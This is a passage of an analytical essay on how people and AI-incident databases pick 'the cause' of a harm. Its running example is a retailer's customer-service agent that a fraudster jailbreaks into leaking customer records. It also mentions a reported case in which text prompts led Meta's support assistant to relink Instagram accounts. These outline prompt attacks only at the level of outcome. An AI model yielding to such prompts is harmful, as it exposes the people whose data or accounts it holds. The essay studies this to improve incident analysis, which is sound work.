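The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made the best-known attempt to state the reasons people pick one cause as the cause, in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Judges often say they settle questions of causation by common sense, without explaining what it consists of. Hart and Honoré looked for its principles in how people ordinarily talk and found two, which Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, calls abnormality and choice.

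Under the abnormality principle, the cause is whatever departed from the usual course of events, such as the short circuit in a house fire. Oxygen is normally a background condition, but it may well be the cause of a fire in a laboratory whose staff take precautions to keep oxygen out. Custom can define what is normal as much as physics can, so an omission can also be a cause, as when someone causes an accident by driving without lights at night.

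The choice principle gives special status to a voluntary act intended to bring about the harm, even if the act was predictable. Such an act can also displace an earlier one as the cause. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) discusses an example from Hart and Honoré in which A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. Just as the flames are dying, B, who has nothing to do with A, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that B caused the forest fire and A did not. They make an exception where the earlier act created an opportunity that people are known to exploit. Lipton's example is a car left unlocked overnight in New York. The owner's carelessness is still a cause of the loss, even though the thief chose to steal the car.

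The jailbreak meets both principles. Whether it also displaces the retailer's carelessness as the cause depends on how ordinary jailbreaks are. Anyone who connects a chatbot to customer records today should expect strangers to try to trick it, so the retailer looks more like the owner of the unlocked car than like A.

Hart and Honoré had no evidence beyond their own sense of English usage, and critics suspected that they were describing how lawyers talk. Summers replies that experiments have since supported both principles, though they need refining. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes one in which Hilton and colleagues told participants about an accident on an icy road. The water that froze had been sprayed there deliberately, put there by someone by accident, or left by a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm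 as the worst.

Lipton's better objection is that some abnormal but-for conditions are not causes at all. Suppose Smith speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a lorry at a junction. If he hadn't sped earlier, he would have reached the junction later and missed the lorry. But people would not blame the crash on the earlier speeding, because it did not make a crash more likely. The same goes for the retailer's early launch if full testing would have missed the jailbreak anyway.

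### Compared with what?

Hart and Honoré noticed that the cause people pick can depend on who is asking. A peasant may say that drought caused a famine in India, while the World Food authority blames the government for failing to build up reserves. A woman whose husband has an ulcer may blame his indigestion on the parsnips he ate, while his doctor blames the ulcer. They explained this by saying that different things are abnormal to different people. Lipton objected that the parsnips would still explain the indigestion even if the husband ate them at every meal.

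Germund Hesslow, a Swedish neuroscientist and philosopher, had offered a different account in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988). On his view, someone who asks for the cause of an outcome is comparing the case with others in which the outcome did not occur, and the cause is the condition that makes the difference between them. The wife compares her husband today with her husband on other days. The doctor compares him with other men who eat parsnips. This is close to Mackie's causal field, but Hesslow used it to explain which condition people pick. Every factor in the retailer case can win, given a suitable comparison:

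| Why did the data leak here, when they did not leak... | Factor picked |
|---|---|
| from the same agent the day before? | the jailbreak |
| from another retailer's agent that received the same prompt? | the model's failure to refuse |
| beyond one record at a shop whose agent also gave in? | the excessive access |
| after the retailer's earlier launches, which it had tested fully? | the cut in testing |
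| in a market where no rival had launched an agent? | the rival's launch |

The account cannot determine which comparison an incident report should use. It also gives no single answer when the two cases differ in several ways at once, as any two real companies do.

### Experiments on norms

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) tested the abnormality principle and asked what purpose it might serve. They start with an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, in which participants read a story about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, although professors often do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Each participant rated one of two statements, either that the professor caused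 the problem or that the assistant did.

Participants mostly agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did, even though the receptionist would have had a pen if either had left one. But they may only have been saying whom they blamed. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave two more stories to 3,422 people, including 327 who said they were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy.

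In the drug story, a patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign. The pharmacist signs properly, but the doctor signs against hospital policy. The patient recovers, so there is nobody to blame. In the machine story, a short circuit occurs only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The machine is designed so that the black wire touches the battery and the red wire stays elsewhere. Both touch it, and again there is nobody to blame, since they are only wires. In a separate experiment, Lauren should oil a factory machine and Jane should not. Neither oils it, and it breaks down.

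| Story | Scale | Mean agreement that the norm-breaker was the cause | Mean agreement that the other was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | 1 to 7 | 5.2 (professor) | 2.8 (assistant) |
| Drug | 1 to 7 | 3.9 (doctor) | 2.5 (pharmacist) |
| Machine | 1 to 7 | 4.9 (red wire) | 2.7 (black wire) |
| Factory | 0 to 6 | 3.34 (Lauren) | 0.37 (Jane) |

The philosophers showed the same pattern, which makes a simple confusion of cause with blame less likely. The drug result is weaker than the others because the doctor's rating of 3.9 falls just short of the midpoint of 4. Participants did not on the whole agree that the doctor had caused the recovery, but they disagreed less strongly than they did about the pharmacist.

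Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people find a cause by imagining how things might have gone otherwise, and that they readily imagine an abnormal event replaced by a normal one but seldom the reverse. "Normal" here combines what usually happens with what should happen. They think the habit is useful because it draws attention to good targets for intervention. Stopping the assistant from taking pens would keep pens on the desk, but the department would then be tolerating the professor's rule-breaking and inconveniencing someone who did nothing wrong.

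Later experiments complicated the picture. People pick the abnormal factor when the outcome needed both, but the *normal* one when either would have been enough, according to the studies that *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) lists. Icard and colleagues (2017) proposed a formula that reproduces both results. James Woodward (2026), in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, sets it out. Let P(C) be how often a factor C occurs and P(A) how often the other factor, A, occurs. If the outcome needs both, then C's strength as a cause is

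1 − P(C) + P(A) × P(C).

This falls as C becomes more common. If either factor would be enough, C's strength is simply P(C), which rises.

Suppose that in a given month one agent in 100 faces a competent jailbreak attempt, and half of all agents have excessive access. The jailbreak then scores 0.995 and the access 0.505, so we should expect people to call the jailbreak the cause. Now suppose that 99 agents in 100 face such an attempt, and only one in ten has excessive access. The jailbreak's score drops to 0.109 and the access scores 0.999, so we should expect people to name the retailer's decision to grant that access as the cause instead of the fraudster's jailbreak, even though the individual leak is the same.

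The more companies share a fault, the less likely people are to name it as the cause of any particular harm, which makes it harder to learn from incidents. Competitive pressure is the least likely to be named, because a rival that launches a product has broken no rule and done nothing unusual.

Woodward finds that the formula fits much but not all of the evidence, and he doubts that it covers pre-emption. When Adams gets in before Brown, people should call Adams the cause no matter how often either man steals. Woodward cites unpublished experiments with simulated collisions that suggest the same.

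### Proximate, root and main cause

People who investigate harms use more formal terms, each with its own rule for selecting a cause. "Proximate cause" ordinarily means the cause nearest to the harm in the sequence of events, but in law it means a cause close enough to the harm to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats it as a limit on responsibility that applies after a court has decided which conditions were causally relevant. Hart and Honoré's two principles are one theory of where that limit falls. The main rival theory is that judges set it on policy grounds. One of its proponents, Jane Stapleton, called the appeal to common sense "an empty slogan".

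To find a root cause, investigators work back from each failure, repeatedly asking why it happened, until they reach something the organisation can correct so that the harm does not recur. There is no settled rule for identifying the "main cause". Most people seem to mean the factor that contributed most, but there are several ways to measure contribution, as the Shapley calculation showed.

| Term | Rule | Pick in the retailer case | What would change the pick |
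|---|---|---|---|
| Proximate cause, in sequence | the last failure before the harm | the model's failure to refuse | describing the events in finer steps |
| Proximate cause, in law | the wrongful act close enough to count | the jailbreak | a finding that the retailer should have expected it |
| Root cause | the furthest point back that the organisation can correct | the cut in testing | asking a regulator, who might go on to the rival's launch |
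| Main cause | the factor that added most to the harm | the excessive access, which turned a leak of one record into a leak of them all | measuring how often leaks happen instead of how large they are |

Three of the four picks concern things the retailer built or decided. Only the legal term points to the fraudster, and that can change.

Safety scientists have had this argument over larger disasters. In 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *What Caused the Bhopal Disaster?*, a paper for a 2018 philosophy of science conference, contrasts the proximate causes with systemic ones that many safety scientists consider more important, such as poor operating conditions, bad safety culture and deficient design. The paper treats the dispute as one about which causes to select, and holds that the selection should be understood through the purposes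 of the people making it.

### The case for naming one cause

If selection depends so much on norms and purposes, one might ask why anyone should insist on a single cause. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Statistics need totals.
2. Prevention needs priorities.
3. Accountability needs an addressee.

From these it seems to follow that an incident report should name one cause.

Giving each harm exactly one cause is easiest to defend as a way to get totals, because the categories then add up to the number of harms and anyone can see which grew since last year. But a database can count harms without attributing them to anything, and then give several factors their own percentages, as with jailbreaks and rushed testing at 83 per cent apiece. Comparisons over time are also less reliable than they look. In the example above, the usual pick moved from the jailbreak to the access because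 jailbreaks became common and access became rare. A coder who follows ordinary habits of speech would record a fall in misuse while fraudsters were attacking nearly everybody. Databases can reduce this drift with a tie-break rule, but their totals then depend on the rule.

The argument from priorities starts from the fact that nobody can fix everything. Its best support comes from Hitchcock and Knobe, who hold that the factor people call the cause is generally a good one to act on, because a measure that corrects something abnormal should also work in the next case, when the rest of the situation is back to normal. However, the cause that is easiest to blame may not be the cheapest to remove. Narrowing the agent's access might take an engineer a day, while catching the fraudster might take the police years. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed treating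 whoever could have avoided the harm at the least cost as the cause, which here would be the retailer. Hitchcock and Knobe mention his proposal and note that their own criteria have nothing to do with economic cost. They also concede that people who apply those criteria perfectly will not always find the best intervention. Woodward goes further and says that people make some selections they should not make if they want to find the best intervention.

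For accountability, a victim needs someone to sue and a regulator needs someone to contact. That does not require a single cause, because courts can hold several parties responsible for one harm. Picking one cause may even leave the victim with nobody to sue, since the choice principle favours the deliberate wrongdoer, and a fraudster who uses a false name and works from another country is hard to sue.

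If people select the cause partly by asking who broke a rule, it is circular to then use their choice as evidence of who broke it. Values affect the selection too. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which supporters and opponents of abortion made different causal judgments about acts intended to bring about the death of a fetus. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, argues that none of this makes causation itself a matter of norms. She may well be right, but incident reports contain people's judgments about causation, and norms do influence those.

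The premises do support the conclusion that a report should say what to fix first and who must answer for the harm. In the retailer case, a sensible reader would probably fix the access first and hold both the fraudster and the retailer to account, without needing to call one factor the cause.

### The 94 per cent figure

The best-known example of a selected cause being used beyond its original purpose comes from road safety. Between 2005 and 2007, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) carried out a national crash survey ordered by Congress. Each crash involved at least one light vehicle that had to be towed away. Investigators went to the scene, recorded at least 600 items of data on drivers, vehicles, roads and surroundings, and normally assigned each crash one "critical reason". Officials then weighted a sample of 5,470 crashes to represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

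In NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), investigators assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes, plus or minus 2.2 points. They assigned it to the vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment in 2 per cent, and the reason was unknown in another 2 per cent. Of the drivers' errors, 41 per cent were recognition failures, such as inattention, and 33 per cent were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions.

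The agency defines the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen, "often the last failure in the causal chain". This is the proximate cause in its sequential sense, and the agency warns that it is not the cause of the crash and does not assign fault. A driver is usually the last person with a chance to prevent a crash, so this definition biases the choice towards drivers. If a car skids on a wet bend, an investigator can record that the driver took it too fast, and the surface, the camber and the missing sign are left out of the percentage. The figure for vehicles is also weak because investigators judged vehicles mainly by looking at them from outside. They mostly found faults in visible parts such as tires and could easily have missed a defect deeper in the car.

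A resident of Weston, Maine, cited the number without the warning when he wrote to the state legislature in support of a bill on vehicle inspections. He said that, according to the agency, drivers cause 94 per cent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 per cent, and he argued that no data showed inspections make roads safer. The survey cannot settle whether they do, because its investigators did not inspect the vehicles in detail.

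Advocates of automated vehicles used the figure on a much larger scale. On its web page about the technology, NHTSA attributed 94 per cent of serious crashes to human error and presented automation as a way to remove that error. That inference fails even if the figure is correct. Removing the driver prevents a crash only if the system that replaces the driver would not have failed in the same conditions. In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, re-examined crashes from the same survey. They estimated that automated vehicles would prevent only about a third of them if the vehicles' sole advantages were that they perceived better than people and never became drunk or drowsy. Many of the remaining crashes came from choices such as speeding, which an automated car would avoid only if its makers put safety ahead of the passenger's wish to arrive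 sooner.

In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, publicly asked the Department of Transportation to stop using the figure. She objected that it relieved everyone except drivers, including the department, of responsibility for making roads safer.

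## Coding one category per harm, and what that distorts

NHTSA's investigators gave each crash one critical reason, and most people who compile large datasets of AI harms similarly use single-label coding, in which each case gets exactly one category on a given question. A compound harm fits several categories, so coders have to reduce them to one. They can use their judgement, follow a tie-break rule (a written rule for which category to use when several apply), or put the case in a residual category such as "Other", which is meant for cases the named categories do not cover.

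Three recent datasets combine these methods in different ways. All three use categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, so if the same harm is coded differently across them, the coding rules are the main reason.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository and its "Other"

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for documents that classify AI risks and entered each category and subcategory as a separate risk. The repository therefore lists risks that people have written about, whether or not they have led to harm. The percentages below come from the March 2025 version, which has 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The latest version has 1,725 risks from 74 documents, according to *Whose Risks Count?*. In both versions, the percentages measure how often writers mention something, which may have little to do with how often it happens.

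Some of the documents sort risks by how they come about, and others by the kind of damage they do. A category like "diffusion of responsibility" has no counterpart in a list that includes "noisy training data", so Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies. One of them, the Causal Taxonomy, consists of three questions.

| Question | Answers and their shares |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | human 39%, AI 41%, Other 20% |
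| Intent: is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, Other 31% |
| Timing: does the risk occur before or after deployment? | before 13%, after 62%, Other 25% |

Each risk gets one answer to each question, and if several answers apply, the coders choose "Other". They do the same if the source is vague. As a result, the 20, 31 and 25 per cent combine three kinds of entry:

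- **Compound.** Generative models use a lot of electricity and water both in training and in use, so the timing is "Other".
- **Ambiguous.** One document warns that the tools for building language models could bring threats. Either people or AI systems might exploit those tools, so the entity is "Other".
- **Unspecified.** Another document says that external tools raise privacy issues, without saying whether anybody means harm. The intent is "Other".

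These are the same three reasons a harm can fail to fit a single category, and each needs a different response. Slattery and colleagues do not report how many entries are of each kind, so the 31 per cent for intent could be mostly risks that arise both on purpose and by accident, or mostly sentences too vague to code.

The size of the "Other" category also weakens comparisons between the named ones. Slattery and colleagues report that writers attribute 41 per cent of risks to AI systems and 39 per cent to people. But "Other" is ten times as large as that gap, and it includes risks to which both people and AI systems contribute. If a few more of the risks in "Other" involve people than involve AI systems, the order reverses.

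### The retailer case under the Causal Taxonomy

In the retailer case, the causal questions have clear answers for each factor considered separately. The retailer cut testing on purpose but did not expect a leak, so its intent counts as "unintentional" under the taxonomy's definition.

| Factor | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | human | intentional | after deployment |
| No refusal | AI | unintentional | after deployment |
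| Excessive access | human | unintentional | before deployment |
| Testing cut | human | unintentional | before deployment |
| Rival's launch | human | unintentional | before deployment |

The leak as a whole involves both answers to every question, so it gets "Other" three times, as do about 7 per cent of the risks in the repository. A document that mentioned only "privacy issues with AI" would get the same code, even though it contains almost no information about the risk and we know the details of the retailer case.

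A coder could avoid this by treating the fraudster as the main cause, since Slattery and colleagues also say the entity question is about the main cause. The leak would then be coded as human, intentional and after deployment, the most common combination in the repository at 18 per cent. But Slattery and colleagues do not explain when a cause is dominant enough for the coder to ignore the others, so one careful coder could put the leak in the largest group and another could put it in the residual one.

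### The single most relevant domain

The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains, such as "misinformation" and "malicious actors and misuse", and divides these into 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, belongs to both of the domains above. The taxonomy has no "Other" category, and when several subdomains apply, the coder chooses the single most relevant one. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed some of them with the team.

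At least five subdomains fit the retailer case:

- 2.1, compromise of privacy
- 2.2, AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks
- 4.3, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation
- 6.4, competitive dynamics
- 7.3, lack of capability or robustness

It is hard to say which of these subdomains is most relevant because they describe different parts of the incident. Subdomain 2.1 describes what happened to the customers, 2.2 and 7.3 describe weaknesses in the agent, 4.3 describes what the fraudster was doing, and 6.4 describes the pressure on the retailer. A privacy lawyer and a security engineer could agree on every fact and still choose different subdomains. If the lawyer chose 2.1, the record would not include a cause.

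Competitive dynamics accounts for 1 per cent of the risks in the repository, but 21 per cent of the documents mention it. Exposure to toxic content accounts for 8 per cent of the risks and appears in 33 per cent of the documents. Writers probably list competition as one risk but divide toxic content into hate speech, violence, pornography and so on. The percentages of risks therefore partly reflect how finely writers divide a subject, much as splitting haste into two factors changed the Shapley shares.

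### RiskNet's eight causal types

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents. They kept the three causal questions from MIT's taxonomy but allowed only two answers to each, which gives eight causal types. Each incident gets exactly one causal type, one of the four risk levels in the EU AI Act, and one or more domain tags.

Removing "Other" forces coders to choose a type, and three of the eight types in the table above fit the retailer's leak. The jailbreak was human, intentional and after deployment; the failure to refuse was AI, unintentional and after deployment; and the other three factors were human, unintentional and before deployment. Zhang and colleagues mention annotation guidelines but give no rule for choosing between types. Working only from news stories, most coders would probably choose the jailbreak.

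A compound harm can also get a type that describes none of its causes. Suppose a coder answers each question about whichever factor comes to mind first. The coder records the entity as AI because the chatbot released the data, the intent as "intentional" because the theft was deliberate, and the timing as after deployment. The record then describes an AI system that deliberately leaked customer data, which is much more alarming than what happened. A RiskNet search for systems that harm people on purpose would include the retailer's chatbot.

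Zhang and colleagues labelled 2,285 incidents for training and testing. A language model suggested the labels and experts reviewed them. They then trained a smaller model on those labels and used it to classify all the incidents. On the test set this model got the entity right for 80 per cent of incidents, the intent for 78 per cent and the timing for 94 per cent. If its errors were independent of each other, it would get all three right for about 59 per cent.

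The "Other" category may also still exist. Zhang and colleagues advise users that incidents in broad categories "such as *Other*" may point to emerging risks, although their list of eight causal types has no such category. Their F1 score of 0.34 for timing is consistent with a third answer to that question. F1 combines how many of a category's cases a model finds with how many of its guesses are correct, and researchers usually average it over the categories. With only two categories, a model that is right 94 per cent of the time cannot average below about 0.48, so either there were more than two categories or the figure is for the rarer category alone. Whether "Other" remained determines whether the coders forced mixed incidents into one of the eight types or set some of them aside.

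The domain tags preserve more. The retailer's leak could have tags for security vulnerabilities, fraud and competitive dynamics at once, although a news story would have to mention the rival for the last one to apply. Even then, the model would often miss that tag. Its score for subdomains is 0.58 when all tags count equally but 0.37 when each subdomain counts equally, so it does much worse on rare subdomains, which probably include competitive dynamics.

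### Six tie-break rules

*Whose Risks Count?* gives each incident a single label to test whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems went on to cause. The study collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, along with filings that the companies involved had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The study then assigned each incident one of MIT's 24 subdomains, which it calls the risk type, and checked whether the company's filings named the same type.

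A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded each incident by following a written codebook. The model had to choose the primary risk that the incident realised and settle close calls by applying six rules in a fixed order.

| Order | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who drove it? | a person deliberately using AI to harm: domain 4 (misuse); the system failing on its own: domain 3 (misinformation) or 7 (system failure) |
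| 2 | Who was the target? | specific victims: 4.3; a population or public opinion: 4.1 |
| 3 | Data or system? | exposed personal data: 2.1; an attack on the AI system, even if data leaked: 2.2 |
| 4 | Information or action? | wrong information that misled someone: 3.1; a wrong action: 7.3 |
| 5 | Bias or accuracy? | biased decisions: 1.1; worse accuracy for one group: 1.3 |
| 6 | Who made the fake political content? | a campaign or other named group: 4.1; a single fake by an unknown person: 3.1 |

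Applied in order, the rules seem to classify the retailer's leak as misuse. A person deliberately used the agent to do harm, which puts the case in domain 4, and the customers were specific victims, which makes it 4.3, fraud. But the case also fits the "data or system" rule almost exactly, because the fraudster attacked the AI system and data leaked as a result. That would make it 2.2, a security vulnerability. The classification depends on whether jailbreaking an agent counts as using AI to do harm or as attacking it.

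The paper includes a real case very similar to the retailer's leak. In April 2026 hackers took over Instagram accounts by using ordinary text prompts to persuade Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. The victims included everyday users, Sephora and the former Obama White House account. The coder chose 2.2. By analogy, the retailer's leak is also 2.2, and the first rule does not apply to people who trick an AI system into working against its owner.

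That is a reasonable reading, but it affects the totals. When the researchers combine risk types into broader groups, they count 2.2 as a "system failure", along with false information and lack of robustness. Fraud is not in that group. The reading of the verb "use" therefore determines whether the retailer's leak adds to the figures for misuse or for system failure.

The codebook reduces this distortion with a separate field for misuse, in the broad sense of any use the provider did not intend. The coder also records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible, with third parties including attackers acting on or through the system. The retailer's complete record would therefore be 2.2 with misuse by a third party. A researcher who looked at both fields would see the fraudster's role, but neither field would show the excessive access or the cut in testing.

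| Dataset | What the retailer's leak gets | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Causal Taxonomy | "Other" three times, or the fraudster's type if the coder calls him the main cause | which causes combined |
| MIT Domain Taxonomy | one of at least five subdomains, by judgement | every cause except the one the coder picks, if the coder picks a cause |
| RiskNet | one of three causal types, plus domain tags | the other causal types |
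| *Whose Risks Count?* | 2.2, plus third-party misuse | access, testing and the rival |

### What happens to competitive pressure

The codebook lists competitive dynamics as a risk type, meaning a race between developers that leads to an unsafe release, but none of the six tie-break rules mentions it or allows it to be recorded alongside a nearer cause. Since an incident has only one type, coding the retailer's leak as a race would leave out both the attack and the fraud. The coder must also support each label with a quotation from the news reports or database records, and may not infer anything they omit. Where only one value is possible, the coder chooses the one that the material centres on. This is unlikely to be a race in the case of a leak, because news reports about leaks seldom centre on another company's launch date.

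The researchers do not say how many incidents they labelled as competitive dynamics, and the number may well be zero. They say that 22 of the 24 types occur among the 1,901 incidents, but do not name the two that don't. The counts they give put about 1,650 incidents under other labels. If their lists of types are complete, at most about 240 incidents are left for competitive dynamics, and these must also include every case of fraud, cyberattack and devaluation of creative work.

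Companies occasionally come close to naming the pressure. In its January 2026 annual report, Meta warned investors that its efforts to launch new products "in a timely manner" could introduce vulnerabilities. Three months later, the hackers took over the Instagram accounts. Filing passages, unlike incidents, can have several risk types, and the coder labeled this one as security vulnerabilities and lack of robustness. This is defensible, because wanting to launch on time is not the same as racing a rival. But few companies will tell their investors more than that about how haste affects safety.

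The effect is much the same in the other two datasets. Under RiskNet's causal types, the rival's launch can be coded only as an unintentional human act before deployment, the same code the excessive access gets. If a regulator used these data to check whether racing leads to leaks, racing would seem almost never to cause them. But that result would come from how the datasets were designed, and racing might cause a great many leaks or none.

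### Totals that depend on the order of the rules

The order of the coding rules can affect the totals more than anything that happened in the incidents. In the invented example of 4,000 deployments in four groups, 10 of the 120 harms involved only jailbreak attempts, 10 involved only rushed testing, and 100 involved both. Even if the coders know all the facts and make no mistakes, their totals depend on how they classify the 100 mixed harms.

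| Rule for the mixed harms | Misuse | Rushed testing | Other | Misuse after everyone stops rushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse wins | 110 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Rushed testing wins | 10 | 110 | 0 | 20 |
| They go to "Other" | 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

If harms with both causes are coded as misuse, misuse accounts for 92 per cent of all the harms. If they are coded as rushed testing, misuse accounts for 8 per cent. Stopping jailbreak attempts would prevent 83 per cent of the harms, which matches neither figure. A reader who used the first row as a guide to prevention would expect better testing to prevent ten harms, when it would prevent 100.

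The last column shows why trends can mislead as well. Suppose every developer stops rushing its testing and fraudsters carry on as before. Only 20 harms remain, all with a jailbreak attempt and no rushed testing, so every rule counts them as misuse. Misuse falls from 110 to 20 under the first rule but doubles from 10 to 20 under the other two. The police might take credit for the fall, or a newspaper might report the rise as a crime wave, although the fraudsters' behaviour has not changed.

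*Whose Risks Count?* classifies incidents first by who drove the harm, as in the first row of the table, and places 43 per cent of its 9,001 incidents in the domain of malicious actors and misuse. We cannot tell from this figure how many of those incidents also involved a faulty system or careless deployment, or how far the figure would fall if the rules came in another order. Among the 1,901 incidents matched to company filings, the same domain makes up only 8 per cent, mainly because 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents had no named company and so could not be matched. Both figures depend on the order of the rules, and the 8 per cent also depends on which incidents could be matched, so neither is simply the share of AI harms due to misuse.

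### How a label steers the remedy

People count harms by category partly to decide what to do about them, so a label also suggests a remedy. In the retailer's case, each plausible label suggests a different one.

| Label | Likely remedy | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3, fraud | catch the fraudster, warn customers | the agent and its access |
| 2.2, security vulnerability | train the model to resist jailbreaks | the access, so that the next successful jailbreak is just as costly |
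| 2.1, privacy | narrow the agent's access to records | the model's weakness and the cut in testing |
| 6.4, competitive dynamics | require a minimum of testing before launch | this agent, which is already in use |

Shah and colleagues recommend combining these remedies for mixed cases, but a single label makes that harder because whoever receives the data sees only one area. The retailer has its own files, so this matters less to it than to people who work from totals, such as a regulator with an enforcement budget or a foundation deciding which research to fund.

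Fraud involving advertisements is one example. The researchers found that most fraud incidents involved a user or an outsider misusing a system, for example to run scam advertisements with deepfakes on Facebook. Such an advertisement reaches its victims only if the platform accepts it and shows it to them. The platform's failure to catch the advertisement would be a system failure if nothing else had gone wrong, but the incident has only one risk type, which is fraud. The codebook has separate fields for the companies that provided or deployed the system, so the record includes the company but not its mistake.

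### A test of category width

The main result of *Whose Risks Count?* is that, for half the incidents, companies did not disclose the risk type either before the incident or in their next report. To test how much this result depends on the categories, the paper repeats the matching with wider ones.

| What counts as a match | All incidents never disclosed | System failures | Social system harms |
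|---|---|---|---|
| the same one of 24 types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| the same one of 7 domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| any AI harm at all | 26% | 20% | 33% |

"Social system harms" are harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem or the concentration of power. They are the most sensitive to how broad the categories are. For example, a warning that a chatbot might be inaccurate covers damage to the information ecosystem when harms are sorted into the seven domains, because both count as misinformation, but not when they are sorted into the 24 types.

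The fall from 50 to 26 per cent comes from letting a company's warning differ more from an incident's label and still count. It does not measure the error that single-label coding introduces, because every incident keeps its one label throughout the test. When the categories widen, an incident with one simple cause can move from "never disclosed" to "disclosed", while a compound incident can stay where it is.

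The test does limit how much compound causes could change the result. Suppose each incident kept its present label, gained one for each of its other causes, and counted as disclosed if the company had warned about any of them. Extra labels could only add matches, so the share never disclosed could not rise above the present 50 per cent. It could not fall below 26 per cent either, because that share of incidents involves companies whose filings mentioned no AI harm. If a company instead had to have warned about every cause, the share would be 50 per cent or higher. Whether the correction raises or lowers the share therefore depends on what one thinks a company ought to disclose.

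### What single labels are good for

When each incident has a single label, the category totals add up to the number of incidents. Single labels also make it possible to compare things that have little else in common, such as a company's risk warning and a later incident. The company cannot know the details of an incident in advance, but it can name a type of harm, and a reader can check whether the incident matches it. The researchers did this for 94 incidents that their method had counted as disclosed, and in 89 of them the filing described the kind of harm that occurred.

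They also shuffled the labels at random among each company's incidents in the same year. With shuffled labels, companies would have warned beforehand about 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social system harms, compared with the real figures of 62 and 1 per cent. Shuffling would have made little difference if the labels were noise, so they evidently reflect something about the incidents, even if they leave out much else.

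But neither advantage requires a single label for causes. Some incidents involve several companies, such as one that built the system and another that deployed it. When the researchers report results by company, they divide each of these incidents equally among the companies responsible, so that it still counts once. They could have divided an incident among several risk types in the same way. An equal split would be arbitrary, as it is with the Shapley value, but so is giving the whole incident to the type chosen under the first rule. The codebook already requires coders to record every type of harm that occurred, such as injury, financial loss or damage to someone's reputation.

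Whether two datasets can be compared also depends more on their coding rules than on their category names. RiskNet and *Whose Risks Count?* both use the subdomain "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", which is the fifth most common in RiskNet, at 9 per cent. An incident in RiskNet can have this tag alongside others, whereas in the other dataset the tag must be chosen instead of them. If its share differs between the two datasets, the cause could be the news sources, the years covered or the rules alone.

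### Why high agreement does not show that the category is right

The strongest evidence for single labels is that different coders choose the same ones. Researchers usually measure this inter-coder agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Whose Risks Count?*, a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, recoded a tenth of the incidents. Its kappa with the main coder was between 0.88 and 0.90 for the risk type. The main coder's kappa with a person who coded 100 incidents was 0.92 across all the labels together. Zhang and colleagues report 0.74 for pairs of experts. All of these values are high by the usual standards.

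Agreement shows that coders understand a rule and apply it consistently, but not that the rule gives the right answer. In the example with 120 harms, two careful coders who gave priority to misuse would agree on every case, for a kappa of 1. So would two coders who gave priority to rushed testing. But the first pair would report that 92 per cent of the harms were misuse, and the second pair would report 8 per cent.

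High agreement can also conceal disagreement about the cases that matter most here, the compound incidents to which several types apply. If the chance of a lucky match is 10 per cent, a kappa of 0.89 means that the coders disagree on about one incident in ten. They would disagree that often if a fifth of the incidents were compound and each coder chose at random between the same two labels for those, while agreeing on all the simple ones. This is probably not what happened, but the kappa alone can't rule it out. To check, someone would have to identify the compound incidents and calculate agreement on them separately.

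The two coders were also not fully independent. Both are Anthropic models, and they used the same codebook and news reports. If the reports leave out the cut in testing, both models will leave it out too, and they will still agree. In RiskNet, the experts reviewed labels that a language model had already suggested, which probably made their answers more alike than if they had started from scratch.

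In *Whose Risks Count?*, the coders also had to say whether the harm first arose in the system's own behaviour, in how people used it, or in wider systems such as markets and institutions. This question comes closest to what single-category coding leaves out, and agreement on it was lower. The kappa between the two models was between 0.73 and 0.80, although there were only three possible answers instead of 24.

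## Coding several categories per harm

Multi-label coding gives each incident every category that applies, so a coder who finds both a fraudster and a faulty system records both. RiskNet's domain tags work this way. Coders don't need tie-break rules because they don't have to choose one category. But the category totals no longer add up to the number of incidents, and coders can disagree about how many labels to give as well as which ones.

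### Three ways to count ten incidents

Suppose a database holds ten invented incidents. Four involve only misuse, three involve only malfunction, and three involve both.

| Method | Misuse | Malfunction | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
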